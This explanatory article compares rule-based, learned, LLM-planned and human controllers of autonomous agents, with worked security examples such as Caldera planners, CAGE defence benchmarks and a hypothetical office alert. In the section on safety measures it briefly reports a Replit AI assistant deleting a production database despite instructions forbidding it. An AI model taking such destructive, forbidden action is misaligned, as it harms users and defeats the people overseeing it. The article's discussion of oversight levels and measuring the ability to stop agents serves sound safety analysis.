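# Rule-based, learned, LLM-planned and human control of autonomous agents: how they compare and when to use each

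## What is being compared, and on what measures?

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out, and observes what changed. A thermostat is a simple example. A more complex one is a program that looks for weaknesses in a company's computers. It scans a machine, finds that the machine accepts remote logins, tries a password, and uses the reply to pick its next step. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the agent reaches its goal, the time or budget runs out, or somebody stops it.

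People use the word "agent" loosely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives an environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. AI companies tend to mean something narrower. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition, which requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. That would exclude thermostats and every scripted security tool. The textbook definition is more useful for a comparison because it leaves open what chooses the actions.

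Control means making that choice. The controller is the part of the agent that makes it, and can be a machine or a person. When the controller changes, the rest of the loop can stay the same, with the same scanner supplying observations and the same tools carrying out actions.

A rule-based controller follows conditions, scripts or models of actions that people wrote in advance. A learned controller is a policy, or mapping from observations to actions, trained on one particular task, usually through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). An LLM-planned controller is a general-purpose large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that reads the situation as text, writes a plan or a next step, and calls software tools to carry it out. Under human control, a person picks each action, approves the actions a machine proposes, or watches and can step in.

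*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated network defence, sorts defensive software in nearly the same way, but it separates scripted agents from planning agents, which build their own sequence of actions from a model of the network. Both are rule-based in the sense above when people write the scripts and the action models.

### Degrees of control

One agent can have different controllers for its goal, its plan and its individual actions. Suppose a client asks for a test of whether an intruder could reach the payroll database. The client has set the goal, but a language model may write the plan, and a script that someone else published years ago may carry out the break-in. Control is also divided in the system that Frydman and colleagues built. Language models propose a change to the network's defences and write the device commands, a fixed check rejects changes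 that cut off legitimate traffic, and people decide separately whether anything goes onto the company's real network.

Researchers have graded how people and machines share control for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a short history of these scales, starting with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment and including the car industry's levels of automated driving. A single number loses information, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. It points out that one system can automate each part to a different degree.

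*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) similarly marks security tools on a scale from 0 to 5, with separate marks for planning, scanning, exploiting (using a weakness to break in) and mitigating (fixing or blocking it). At level 2 a language model plans and a person does the rest; at level 3 the machine plans, scans and exploits. Marking these tasks separately is a good idea, but the placing of particular products deserves some caution because Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that develops one of the ranked tools.

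They help with a case like XBOW, an AI penetration tester that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but Mayoral-Vilches points out that their security team reviewed the findings before submitting them. So "autonomous" describes how XBOW carried out the attacks, but not the decision about what to submit, which people made.

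Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what the user still has to do. The user may be an operator who directs everything, a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who permits the risky steps, or an observer. They argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and even a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unwatched in the background. If a person must approve every command a language model gives, a trial therefore tests the model and the person together, and its results do not transfer to the model alone.

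The degree of human control can also change while the software stays the same. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users of that programming agent more often let it proceed without checking each action, but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, and both habits count as human control.

### The four measures

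Speed covers both latency, the delay between an observation and the action that follows, and completion time, which is how long the whole task takes. A controller with lower latency can still take longer to finish. One that takes a minute per action and needs five actions finishes in five minutes, while one that takes a millisecond per action but needs a million actions takes nearly seventeen minutes. Slow runs can be hard to see in an average, so Lassiter and Bent give a formula for percentiles. With the N completion times sorted from fastest to slowest, the percentile for a fraction q is the time at position qN, rounded up. For 200 runs and q = 0.95, that is the 190th time. Where a person has to approve actions, the measured time should include the wait for their response.

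Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what the agent did, why it did it, and whether it would do it again. An auditor can check what the agent did by comparing its log with an independent record, such as captured network traffic, and counting the actions missing from the log. Checking why is harder, but one test is to remove the circumstance the agent gave as its reason and see whether its choice changes.

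*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task several times under identical conditions. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. The paper also compares the sequences of actions in each run, because differences between them complicate an audit even when the outcome is always the same.

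Adaptability is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those the controller was built or trained for. The simplest measure is a ratio, success under changed conditions divided by success under the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues apply this ratio to mild disturbances: tools that time out, reordered data fields, and reworded instructions. Moving an agent to a network it has never seen is a bigger change, and so is an opponent who deliberately alters the conditions, which their study leaves out. Readers therefore need to know what the experimenters changed to interpret the ratio.

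Safety control is the means of keeping an agent within set limits, stopping it, and undoing what it did. To measure how well an agent stays within limits, Rabanser and colleagues calculate a risk figure. They multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of the worst breach in each of those tasks, graded 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If an agent breaks a rule in 2 tasks out of 100, once trivially (0.25) and once badly (1), the figure is 0.02 × 0.625, or 0.0125. Because a figure this low can include a serious breach, they keep safety out of their overall average, where one catastrophe in a hundred runs would barely change the result. They mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

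An agent that has never broken a rule still has poor safety control if nobody can halt it. The ability to stop an agent and undo its actions therefore needs separate measures, for instance the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action, and the share of its actions that somebody can reverse.

These measures should be reported alongside task success, because an agent that immediately gives up on every task is fast, perfectly repeatable and harmless. The adaptability ratio can also mislead. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time in both settings scores 1, while one that drops from 90% to 60% scores 0.67 despite being far more useful in both. Task success alone is also inadequate, because it can give the same score to an agent that fails on the same few tasks every time and one that fails at random, and it counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted file as equal failures.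 Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so reliability has to be measured separately.

### The security settings

Much of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have run several kinds of controller on similar jobs. The best known is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In most tests, the testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. A successful break-in often reveals more machines, so the testers return from attack to discovery. Human testers followed this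 agent loop long before anyone automated the work.

Adversary emulation is narrower. Testers replay a known attacker's behaviour to find out whether the defences detect it and respond. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which describes a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, distinguishes emulation from red teaming, where testers think like an attacker without working from intelligence about a particular one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a library of emulation plans with step-by-step actions and the commands to run. Because emulation calls for faithful repetition and penetration testing calls for finding something new, a controller that suits one may be a poor choice for the other.

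In automated network defence, the agent watches for signs of intrusion and responds by blocking traffic, isolating a machine or changing a configuration. Disconnecting every machine would stop any attack, so Frydman and colleagues count a defence as successful only if it hinders the attacker and keeps the local network and the internet connection working.

Where a trial takes place matters as much as the job. A simulator represents the network as an abstract graph or a table of states, and an attack is a change of state in a program. An emulated network runs real operating systems and protocols, and sometimes the manufacturers' own device software, on virtual hardware. (Adversary emulation is something different, though people often do it on emulated networks.) A live network is the one an organisation depends on. Frydman and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity and speed. Simulators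 are fast, which suits learned controllers because they need practice, but they cannot reveal the side effects of real configuration changes. In a simulator, "block this machine" always does what it should. On an emulated network, it is a firewall command that may contain a mistake or cut off the mail server, and on a live network the same failure would leave people without email.

The four measures are harder to apply in security work, partly because the target is unfamiliar. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* defines three kinds of test by how much the testers are given. In a black-box test they receive only the target's identity. In a white-box test they get documentation, source code and network diagrams, and in a grey-box test they get something in between, such as an ordinary user's account. The less the testers know beforehand, the more the controller has to work out during the test.

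Actions can also do damage, even when they seem harmless. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) reports two accidents caused by ping sweeps, which check every address on a network for devices. One sweep made a nine-foot robotic arm swing about 180 degrees while a person was in the room, though out of reach. Another froze a system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. Duggan recommends reading configuration files, listening passively, and scanning a duplicate system instead. These methods are safer but can make the job harder. NIST acknowledges that skilled testers can reduce the risk of damage but never remove it.

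A penetration test also needs the owner's permission, because in many countries breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime. The scope is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised, and the rules of engagement fix how the test may proceed. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, these rules also give the team authority to carry out defined activities without asking again. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a practitioners' guide, warns that neglecting this preparation can end in legal trouble.

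Staying in scope conflicts with adaptability. When an agent returns from attack to discovery, it keeps finding machines that nobody listed, and the most promising route may run through one of them. Human control doesn't guarantee staying in scope either. Duggan describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. They strayed into a part of it that connected to the pipeline controls, the control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours.

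## How does each kind of controller choose the next action?

An invented case helps compare the four kinds of controller. A small office has twelve computers and a file server. At 3 a.m., monitoring software raises an alert because PC-7, the bookkeeper's computer, has begun contacting an unfamiliar internet address once a minute. The cause could be malware reporting to an intruder, or a backup program that somebody installed the day before. The agent can watch PC-7 by recording its traffic, isolate it from the network, reboot it, or do nothing. After each choice, the agent observes the result and chooses again.

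### Rule-based controllers

The simplest rule-based controller uses condition-action rules, which have the form "if this is true, do that". The office might write four:

1. If a machine raises an alert and is sending out large files, isolate it.
2. If a machine raises an alert, watch it.
3. If a machine has stopped responding, reboot it.
4. Otherwise, do nothing.

PC-7 is not sending large files, so rule 2 applies and the controller watches it. If PC-7 starts sending large files, rules 1 and 2 both apply, and the controller must choose between them. It might take the first rule on the list that applies, or the one with the most specific condition. Here both methods choose rule 1, which isolates PC-7. But if rule 2 were listed before rule 1, a controller that takes the first match would keep watching while PC-7 sent the files.

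These rules have no memory, so a machine that raises the same alert every night gets the same response every night. A finite-state controller adds memory by tracking a state. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes it as a set of entries (q, o, a, q′), meaning that in state q, after observation o, the controller takes action a and moves to state q′. With the entries (normal, alert, watch, suspicious) and (suspicious, alert, isolate, contained), the controller watches the machine after the first alert and isolates it after the next.

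These rules don't include the office's goal. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) calls this way of choosing actions reactive selection. It is efficient because designers fix the response to each situation beforehand, but the goal stays implicit, and changing it requires rewriting the rules. In deliberative selection, the controller has an explicit goal, predicts the effects of the available actions, and picks the best option by some criterion.

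A classical planner works in this second way. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines a planning problem by a set of facts F, a set of actions O, an initial state I and a goal G. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the controller can take it, and effects, which add or delete facts. The notation comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971.

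Suppose the office wants a recording of the suspicious traffic, PC-7 off the network, and nothing suspicious left in its memory. Somebody writes these action models, making isolation a precondition for rebooting so that an intruder can't reinfect the machine as it restarts:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds | Facts it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | PC-7 is online | A recording exists | None |
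| Isolate | PC-7 is online | PC-7 is offline | PC-7 is online |
| Reboot | PC-7 is offline | Memory is clean | None |
| Do nothing | None | None | None |

At the start, the only fact is that PC-7 is online. If the planner tries isolation first, it can then reboot but can no longer record any traffic, so it backtracks and tries watching first. This gives the plan watch, isolate, reboot, which reaches the goal. The planner derives this order from the preconditions. If the office no longer wanted a recording, the planner would use the same action models to return the plan isolate, reboot.

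Four actions can form about a million ten-step sequences, and Geffner notes that complete planning methods take time that grows exponentially, or worse, with the number of variables. Planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal. They often do this by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never delete facts. For PC-7, the easier version takes three actions from the start, so the estimate is 3. After the watch action, the estimate falls to 2. If the plan isolates PC-7 first, even the easier version has no solution, because no action puts PC-7 back online, so the planner can drop that branch without exploring it.

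Classical planning also assumes that the controller sees the whole state, that each action has one certain result, and that nothing changes by itself. None of these assumptions holds in the office. For instance, some malware survives a reboot, and an intruder might move to PC-8 while the agent is still watching PC-7. One remedy Geffner describes is to follow a plan until an observation contradicts a prediction, then plan again.

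### Caldera's planners

Caldera, a free adversary-emulation platform from the American non-profit MITRE, has used both fixed sequences and planning. MITRE also offers it for manual tests and automated incident response. A central server sends commands to small programs on the machines under test. These programs are called "agents", but a component on the server, the "planner", chooses the actions. Each action, or "ability", carries out one known attack technique. When a command returns, a parser extracts facts from its output, such as a username or a folder location, which later commands can use.

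MITRE's *Learning the terminology* lists three simple planners. One runs the abilities in a set order, another sends them all at once, and a third groups them by purpose, such as discovering machines or moving between them. An ability can run only if the facts it needs are available. Even when the order is fixed, the details can vary. A plain script that logs in to PC-9 as Steve fails if Steve has no account there, whereas an ability can leave the machine and username blank for the server to fill in with whatever the operation has found.

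Facts can also change the order of actions. MITRE's *How to Build Planners* describes a planner that first tries to gain administrator rights on a machine. If that works, the planner sets up access that survives a reboot before collecting data. If it fails, the planner collects data immediately, in case it soon loses access to the machine. It then looks for other machines, moves on if it has found a usable route, and otherwise stops. This planner is a finite-state controller, and people wrote every transition in it.

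Planning by search proved harder. *Automated Adversary Emulation* describes the planner that Miller, Alford and colleagues built for Caldera in 2018 and explains why an attacker can't simply compute a plan and follow it. In the paper's example, an intruder on one workstation wants to reach another. An intruder with a map of the network could easily find the route. They would take Steve's password from the first machine, use it to log in to two more in turn, take Ritchie's password from the last of them, and use that to log in to the target. A real intruder has no map and initially knows of only one machine. Stealing stored passwords may reveal any number of unfamiliar accounts, so a planner can't list the possible results in advance and prepare a branch for each.

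Their planner therefore alternates between planning and acting. It updates its picture of the network, finds the abilities whose preconditions hold, builds plans up to a fixed length, and scores them. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, reads the result, and starts again. The score of a plan with actions a₁ to aₙ is

R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n

where R is a reward that people assign to each type of action. An action worth 12 contributes 12 points if it comes first but only 4 if it comes third, so plans that reach valuable actions early score higher. This planner replaced a hard-coded finite-state machine and managed to take over entire lab networks. Miller and colleagues ran no rigorous trials of it, however, and the number of plans grew rapidly with their length.

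MITRE later dropped it. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) reports that people were adding abilities faster than anyone could write full action models for them, and that the platform by then came with nearly a thousand. A developers' discussion, MITRE's *Adversary Mode in Caldera 2.x*, describes parsers as the modern replacement for effects. But a parser reports an effect after the command has run, while a search has to predict it beforehand. The planners that came with Caldera in 2022 went back to fixed priorities and stages.

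Bounty Hunter, an add-on planner, restores some of the prediction. Bounty Hunter's *Autonomous, reward-driven planning* explains that the planner links abilities through the facts they produce and need, then passes rewards backwards along the links. In its example, the goal, sending a sensitive folder out of the network, has a reward of 1,000. Compressing the folder, which has to happen first, gets 401, and finding it gets 161. These figures fit a reward of 1 for each preparatory step and a discount of 0.4, since 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401 and 1 + 0.4 × 401 is about 161. The planner runs the highest-valued ability whose requirements are met, so it starts by finding the folder.

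The method depends on how complete the links are. A planner that follows them strictly may steal an empty folder, because no precondition requires the folder to contain anything. To prevent this, a Bounty Hunter user has to notice the gap and add a rule that locks the compression step until another ability has put files in the folder.

### Learned controllers

Nobody writes rules for a learned controller. People choose a scoring system instead, and training adjusts the controller until its choices score well.

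At each step, the controller receives an observation, such as the status of all twelve computers in the office, and takes one of the four actions. A reward follows each action as a number, such as −2 for isolating a machine or −10 when an intruder reaches the file server. The policy maps observations to actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability and draw one at random.

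Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, define this as

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1)]

where π is the policy, r is the reward at each step, T is the number of steps, and E means the average over everything that chance affects. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

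The discount factor γ can change which action is best. Suppose that half of all alerts like PC-7's are real, that a real intruder reaches the file server five steps later, for a reward of −10, and that isolating PC-7 now prevents this but has a reward of −2. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9⁵ × (−10), or about −2.95, so the best policy is to isolate PC-7. With γ = 0.5, doing nothing has an expected value of only about −0.16, so the best policy is to leave PC-7 alone. The people who set the rewards and the discount therefore partly determine which action the controller chooses.

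CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest, posed a larger version of this problem. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes how each entry defended a simulated network that supports a factory, choosing among 145 actions. The defender could examine machines, lay decoys, remove an intruder, or restore a machine to a clean state. At each step it lost 0.1 points for every ordinary machine under the intruder's full control, except the one where the intruder began, and 1 point for every such server. It also lost 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 for a disruption of the factory's main server. Removing an intruder carried no penalty but failed once the intruder had full control, while restoring still worked, so a good policy had to act early or accept the penalty for restoring.

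Training starts with a policy whose parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, are close to random. The policy picks actions in a simulator, which returns observations and rewards. The training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to make actions that led to good scores more likely, and the process repeats. The reinforcement-learning methods that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison had budgets of roughly 2 or 10 million steps. Training happens in a simulator because, at one decision a minute, 2 million steps in the real office would take nearly four years, and a half-trained controller would be rebooting people's computers during that time.

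When the office deploys the policy, it normally freezes the parameters. The program then receives no reward and doesn't learn; it only computes an action from what it observes. It can still have a short-term memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an internal state that is updated with each new observation and that the policy uses to pick the next action. The policy may therefore respond differently if PC-7 raises a second alert, but only in ways it learned during training.

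The list of actions is also fixed, so a policy with four outputs cannot take an action outside those four. Geffner points out that standard neural networks also take inputs of a fixed size. A policy trained on inputs describing twelve computers therefore cannot take in a thirteenth unless its designers allowed for one.

### LLM-planned controllers

An LLM-planned controller is a language model inside an ordinary program. The model only produces text, so the program has to supply its input and carry out what it writes.

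For PC-7, the program first assembles a prompt from the office's instructions (protect the file server, avoid interrupting work), descriptions of the available tools, and the alert. The model writes a short plan, perhaps to record the traffic, find out which program is responsible, and isolate PC-7 if nobody recognises that program. It then writes a tool call, a line in a set format that requests a ten-minute recording. The surrounding program makes the recording, which shows ten short connections, all from a program called NightSave, and adds this result to the prompt. The model then revises its plan. It may do nothing and leave a message for the morning if the office's notes list NightSave as the new backup software, or call the isolation tool if they don't.

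*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies tool use, feedback and memory as what turns a language model into an agent. Early systems lacked some of these. PentestGPT, from 2023, could suggest an attack strategy, but a person had to type every command and paste the output back. Later systems ran the commands themselves, but on long jobs the text piled up until the model's reasoning got worse. Designers responded by dividing the work among several models, so that each had less to read.

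The model draws on its parameters and its context. The parameters hold general knowledge learned from a huge body of text during pretraining, such as what backup traffic looks like or how to write a firewall command. The context is everything in the current prompt, and it supplies the particulars, such as that PC-7 belongs to the bookkeeper and that NightSave arrived yesterday. As in a learned controller, the parameters usually stay fixed while the agent runs. The context changes with every result and is lost when the run ends unless the program saves it.

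An experiment cited by He and colleagues separates what a model learned in pretraining from what it is given in its prompt. Researchers gave GPT-4 fifteen software vulnerabilities that had become public after its training data ended. It exploited 87% of them when the prompt included the published description, and 7% when it didn't. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ability. But the limit remains, because no model's pretraining contains last week's vulnerability or the layout of a private network.

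*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), which put language models into a later CAGE environment, argues that operators could also switch defensive strategies by rewriting the prompt, without retraining. The office could add a sentence to the prompt about avoiding isolation during payroll week. A learned controller would probably need new rewards and more training to make the same exception.

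Some LLM-planned controllers can add to their own list of actions. *Toward Intelligent and Secure Cloud* (2024) describes a defence agent for cloud systems that first searches a library for a suitable response. If it finds none, the language model writes a new script, and the system checks the syntax, analyses the code and runs it in an isolated test environment before deploying it. Creating new actions is useful in an unfamiliar attack, but it makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

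### Human control

In direct operation, a person reads the alert and picks the action. People rarely work out a complete plan first. Miller and colleagues describe human attackers as having a mental playbook of goals and familiar moves, and deciding the order as they go. An administrator defending the office would probably do the same, and could also ask the bookkeeper about NightSave, which none of the agent's four actions allows it to do.

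With approval before action, the controller recommends an action, such as isolating PC-7, and waits for a person to approve it. Under supervision with a veto, the controller gives notice that it will isolate PC-7 in ten minutes and does so unless somebody objects. The two arrangements look alike when a person is paying attention, but they have opposite results when nobody responds. If nobody responds to a 3 a.m. message, requiring approval leaves PC-7 online until morning, while the veto arrangement isolates it at 3:10.

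Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale places these arrangements between full human and full machine control. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrowing them from a full list to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and then always informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

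Designers might move up the scale when waiting for a person's approval would be fatal. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) discusses a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. A newer type takes control by itself if the pilot doesn't respond, since the pilot may be unconscious. This puts it at level 7. Waiting for approval makes more sense in the office, where isolating the wrong machine could stop the payroll.

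The level can also vary by action. The office might let its controller watch any machine without approval, but require approval before it isolates one.

Another set of terms describes how involved the person is. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines a human in the loop as someone who influences most or all of a system's decisions. A human on the loop supervises but usually doesn't need to intervene, and a human out of the loop rarely or never watches. An approval gate on every action puts the person in the loop, and a veto usually puts them on it. An administrator who never opens the notices of actions they could veto is out of the loop in practice.

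*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises the ten-level scale for implying that more automation always means less human control, and proposes measuring the two separately. The criticism seems right for PC-7. A controller can be highly automated, isolating machines within a second, and still leave an administrator in charge by letting them set its limits and reverse any isolation with one click. The scale is still useful for describing who acts first and what happens if the person doesn't respond.

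### Borderline cases

Many real systems have features of more than one class, so the clearest way to classify them is by what turns the current observation into the next action while the agent is running. If a person makes or approves the choice, the agent is under human control. The controller is LLM-planned if a general language model works out the action in text, learned if the action comes from parameters fitted to that particular task, and rule-based if it comes from explicit conditions or action models. The class doesn't depend on who or what built the controller, though that is worth recording.

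Geffner makes a related distinction between learners and solvers. Both map inputs to outputs, but a learner derives the whole mapping from experience beforehand, while a solver, such as a classical planner, computes each output from a model when it is needed. A learned policy and a planner might both choose to isolate PC-7, but only the planner would work out the consequences from a description of what each action does.

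A language model is also a learned system, but its general training doesn't fix the task, which it receives as text. A practical test is to change the written goal and see whether the agent's choices change to match without retraining. An LLM-planned controller should pass this test. An ordinary learned policy can take a new goal only if its designers made goals part of the observation, and even then it can handle only the kinds of goal it was trained on.

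Reinforcement learning on security tasks makes the distinction between LLM-planned and learned controllers less clear. He et al. describe penetration-testing models from 2025 and 2026 that are rewarded for results a program can check, such as gaining full control of a machine or capturing a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves a break-in. Through this training, models can discover attacks that weren't in any human demonstration. They remain LLM-planned as long as they read the situation as text, plan in text, and respond to new instructions. But if narrow training left a model pursuing the same goal regardless of its prompt, it would behave like a learned controller that outputs text. Evaluators should record which tasks a model trained on, since success on those tasks is weaker evidence of general ability.

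A language model can also write rules that run without it. Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents the source code of simulated environments and asked them to write programs that choose the actions. In one program, for combat in the game *StarCraft*, a unit retreats when an enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units. The programs beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which works without a model of its environment, on 15 of 16 tasks that allowed practice. On one maze task, the coding agents needed 1,789 practice steps to reach the target score, while DreamerV3, a stronger learning method, needed 400,000. The coding agents did worse on simulated walking and running, which require precise continuous movement. They also had the advantage of seeing the environment's source code, whereas network defenders don't have an intruder's source code.

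This kind of rule-writing is generally harder when there is an opponent. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a language model wrote complete Python programs to play 16 one-player text games, improving each program over an average of about 89 rounds. The researchers left out two-player games because playing them well depends on reasoning about the opponent's strategy, which often requires search during the game.

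The language model plays no part while these programs run, so most of them are rule-based controllers, although the usual definition assumes that people write the rules. Possibly nobody has even read the rules a model writes, so we can't assume that at least one person has understood them, as we can with rules that people write.

A controller's label also depends on what its program contains. One of Zhang and colleagues' coding agents wrote a program to control a simulated running robot. The program predicts each action with a statistical formula fitted to ten recorded runs. This is a learned controller, even though a language model wrote the code, because its choices come from parameters fitted to task data.

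An agent that uses different controllers for different decisions needs more than one label, whether or not its designers combined them deliberately. Frydman and colleagues mention Agent-NIRS, in which a language model reads intrusion alerts and generates firewall rules. The model chooses which rule to add, and the rule then determines what happens to each piece of traffic. Anyone measuring speed or auditability therefore has to specify which decision they are measuring, because the model may take seconds to write a rule that the firewall applies in far less time.

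## How fast is each controller?

Response time is the time from an event to the end of the action taken in response. It has four parts: observing the event, deciding what to do, waiting for a person's approval if it is required, and executing the action. Suppose an alert about PC-7 takes 2 seconds to appear, the controller takes 1 second to choose isolation, an administrator takes 20 minutes to approve it, and the firewall takes 5 seconds to apply it. The response takes 20 minutes and 8 seconds, and a controller that decided a thousand times faster would shorten it by less than a second.

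A controller that follows condition-action rules decides almost instantly, because a computer can check thousands of conditions in a fraction of a second. (A classical planner can take much longer if it has many possible plans to search.) Observing usually takes longer than deciding. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that raises an alert when one machine makes more than 25 logins within ten seconds. In 50 trials, the alert came within 2.5 seconds. Part of the delay depends on the intruder, since the rule can't apply before the 26th login, and an intruder who logs in once a minute never triggers it.

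### Learned and LLM-planned controllers in one simulator

Castro, Campbell and colleagues timed learned and LLM-planned controllers on the same task in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). The task was CAGE Challenge 4, a successor to the contest described earlier. Five agents defend a simulated network together, but each sees only its own part and can send the others one byte per step. Simulated employees try to work while an attacker spreads from a contractor's network. The defenders lose points when employees can't use a machine or service, so scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

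Experiments with LLM-planned defenders took 104 times as long as those with learned defenders, averaging 4,704.6 seconds (about 78 minutes) compared with 45.2 seconds. Neither figure includes preparation. Each experiment ran for two episodes of 500 steps. In the learned setup, all five defenders used KEEP, a controller from the contest that the researchers retrained with their own messaging scheme. In the LLM-planned setup, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose every action. At each step, it received a fixed task description and a text version of what the agent could see, and it returned an action with a reason.

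These times allow a rough estimate of how long one decision took. Suppose that each figure covers both episodes, and that all five agents decide at every step, one after another. An experiment then contains 2 × 500 × 5 = 5,000 decisions, which gives

4,704.6 / 5,000 ≈ 0.94 seconds per LLM decision

45.2 / 5,000 ≈ 0.009 seconds per learned decision

Both results include the time the simulator needs to update the network. Castro and colleagues also mention that choosing an action took about 150 times as long with the language model as with the learned policy, which makes it possible to separate the two. If H is the simulator's own time and L is the total time the learned defenders spend deciding, then

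H + L = 45.2

H + 150L = 4,704.6

The solution is L ≈ 31.3 seconds and H ≈ 13.9 seconds. A learned decision then takes about 6 milliseconds, while an LLM decision still takes about 0.94 seconds.

Both estimates double if the reported times are for a single episode. If the five agents called the language model simultaneously, one call could have taken up to 4.7 seconds. The learned figure is probably a little low, because KEEP makes no choice while an earlier action is still running. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), which examines the simulator's code and scoring, reports this detail about KEEP.

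The learned defenders also scored better, with a mean reward across several attack strategies of −493 (standard deviation 96), compared with −2,547 (standard deviation 499) for the LLM-planned team. Even with only two episodes, the gap is too large to be chance. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting services, the LLM-planned team did worse than no defence.

Slow decisions can't have caused the low score, because the simulator waits for every defender to choose before the network changes. A model that took an hour per step would have received the same reward for the same choices. On a live network, the intruder would keep working during that hour, so slow decisions probably do more harm than the experiment shows.

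Other features of the experiment put the language model at a disadvantage. KEEP had trained on the contest's reward, but the researchers left any mention of a reward out of the language model's prompt because they wanted to see how a model would behave in a realistic incident. They also warned in the prompt that restoring a machine or blocking traffic could disrupt users, which may be why the model avoided those actions.

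The prompt also omitted the Sleep action, so the model had no way to wait. According to Rice and colleagues, restoring a machine in CAGE 4 takes five steps, removing an intruder takes three, and analysing a machine or placing a decoy takes two. The simulator discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy. The prompt told the model when an action was in progress but still required a new one, and the agent slept only if the model's answer was unreadable. If an agent kept choosing two-step actions, every other call would have been wasted, so calling the model only when an agent was free could have cut the running time by about half.

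The prompt may also have hurt GPT-4o-mini's score. The researchers gave it the role of a security expert and some worked examples because the other two models had scored best with this combination in a preliminary test. In that test, GPT-4o-mini scored −3,810 with the role and −2,888 with bare instructions, though the difference could be noise. GPT-4o-mini is also small and now old. When the researchers replaced just one of the five learned defenders with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini got the best reward of the models they tried but was also the slowest.

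The language model's extra second does produce a written reason, which KEEP doesn't supply. Castro and colleagues sorted 499 reasons from one episode with o3-mini into four groups:

- In 202 cases, the model saw nothing suspicious and analysed machines or placed decoys as a precaution.
- In 103, it responded to repeated minor alerts or to warnings from other defenders.
- In 93, it tried to find out why an earlier decoy or analysis had failed.
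- In 101, it checked on decoys that were still being set up.

Some of the reasons contained errors, such as attributing a message to the wrong defender or changing the meaning of an action. KEEP behaved more passively and mostly monitored, slept or removed intruders.

Newer experiments have reversed the ranking on quality but provide less information about speed. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested six language models in another simulator, Cyberwheel. On a network of 1,010 machines, the attacker spread to another machine in 1% of steps against Llama-3.3-70B and in about 18% against a learned controller trained for that network. The language model chose an action at every step and which part of the network to defend at every fifth step, so a 100-step episode required 120 decisions. It ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip,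 but the paper doesn't report how long the decisions took. Llama-3.3-70B is also well behind the best current models, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a current model would decide.

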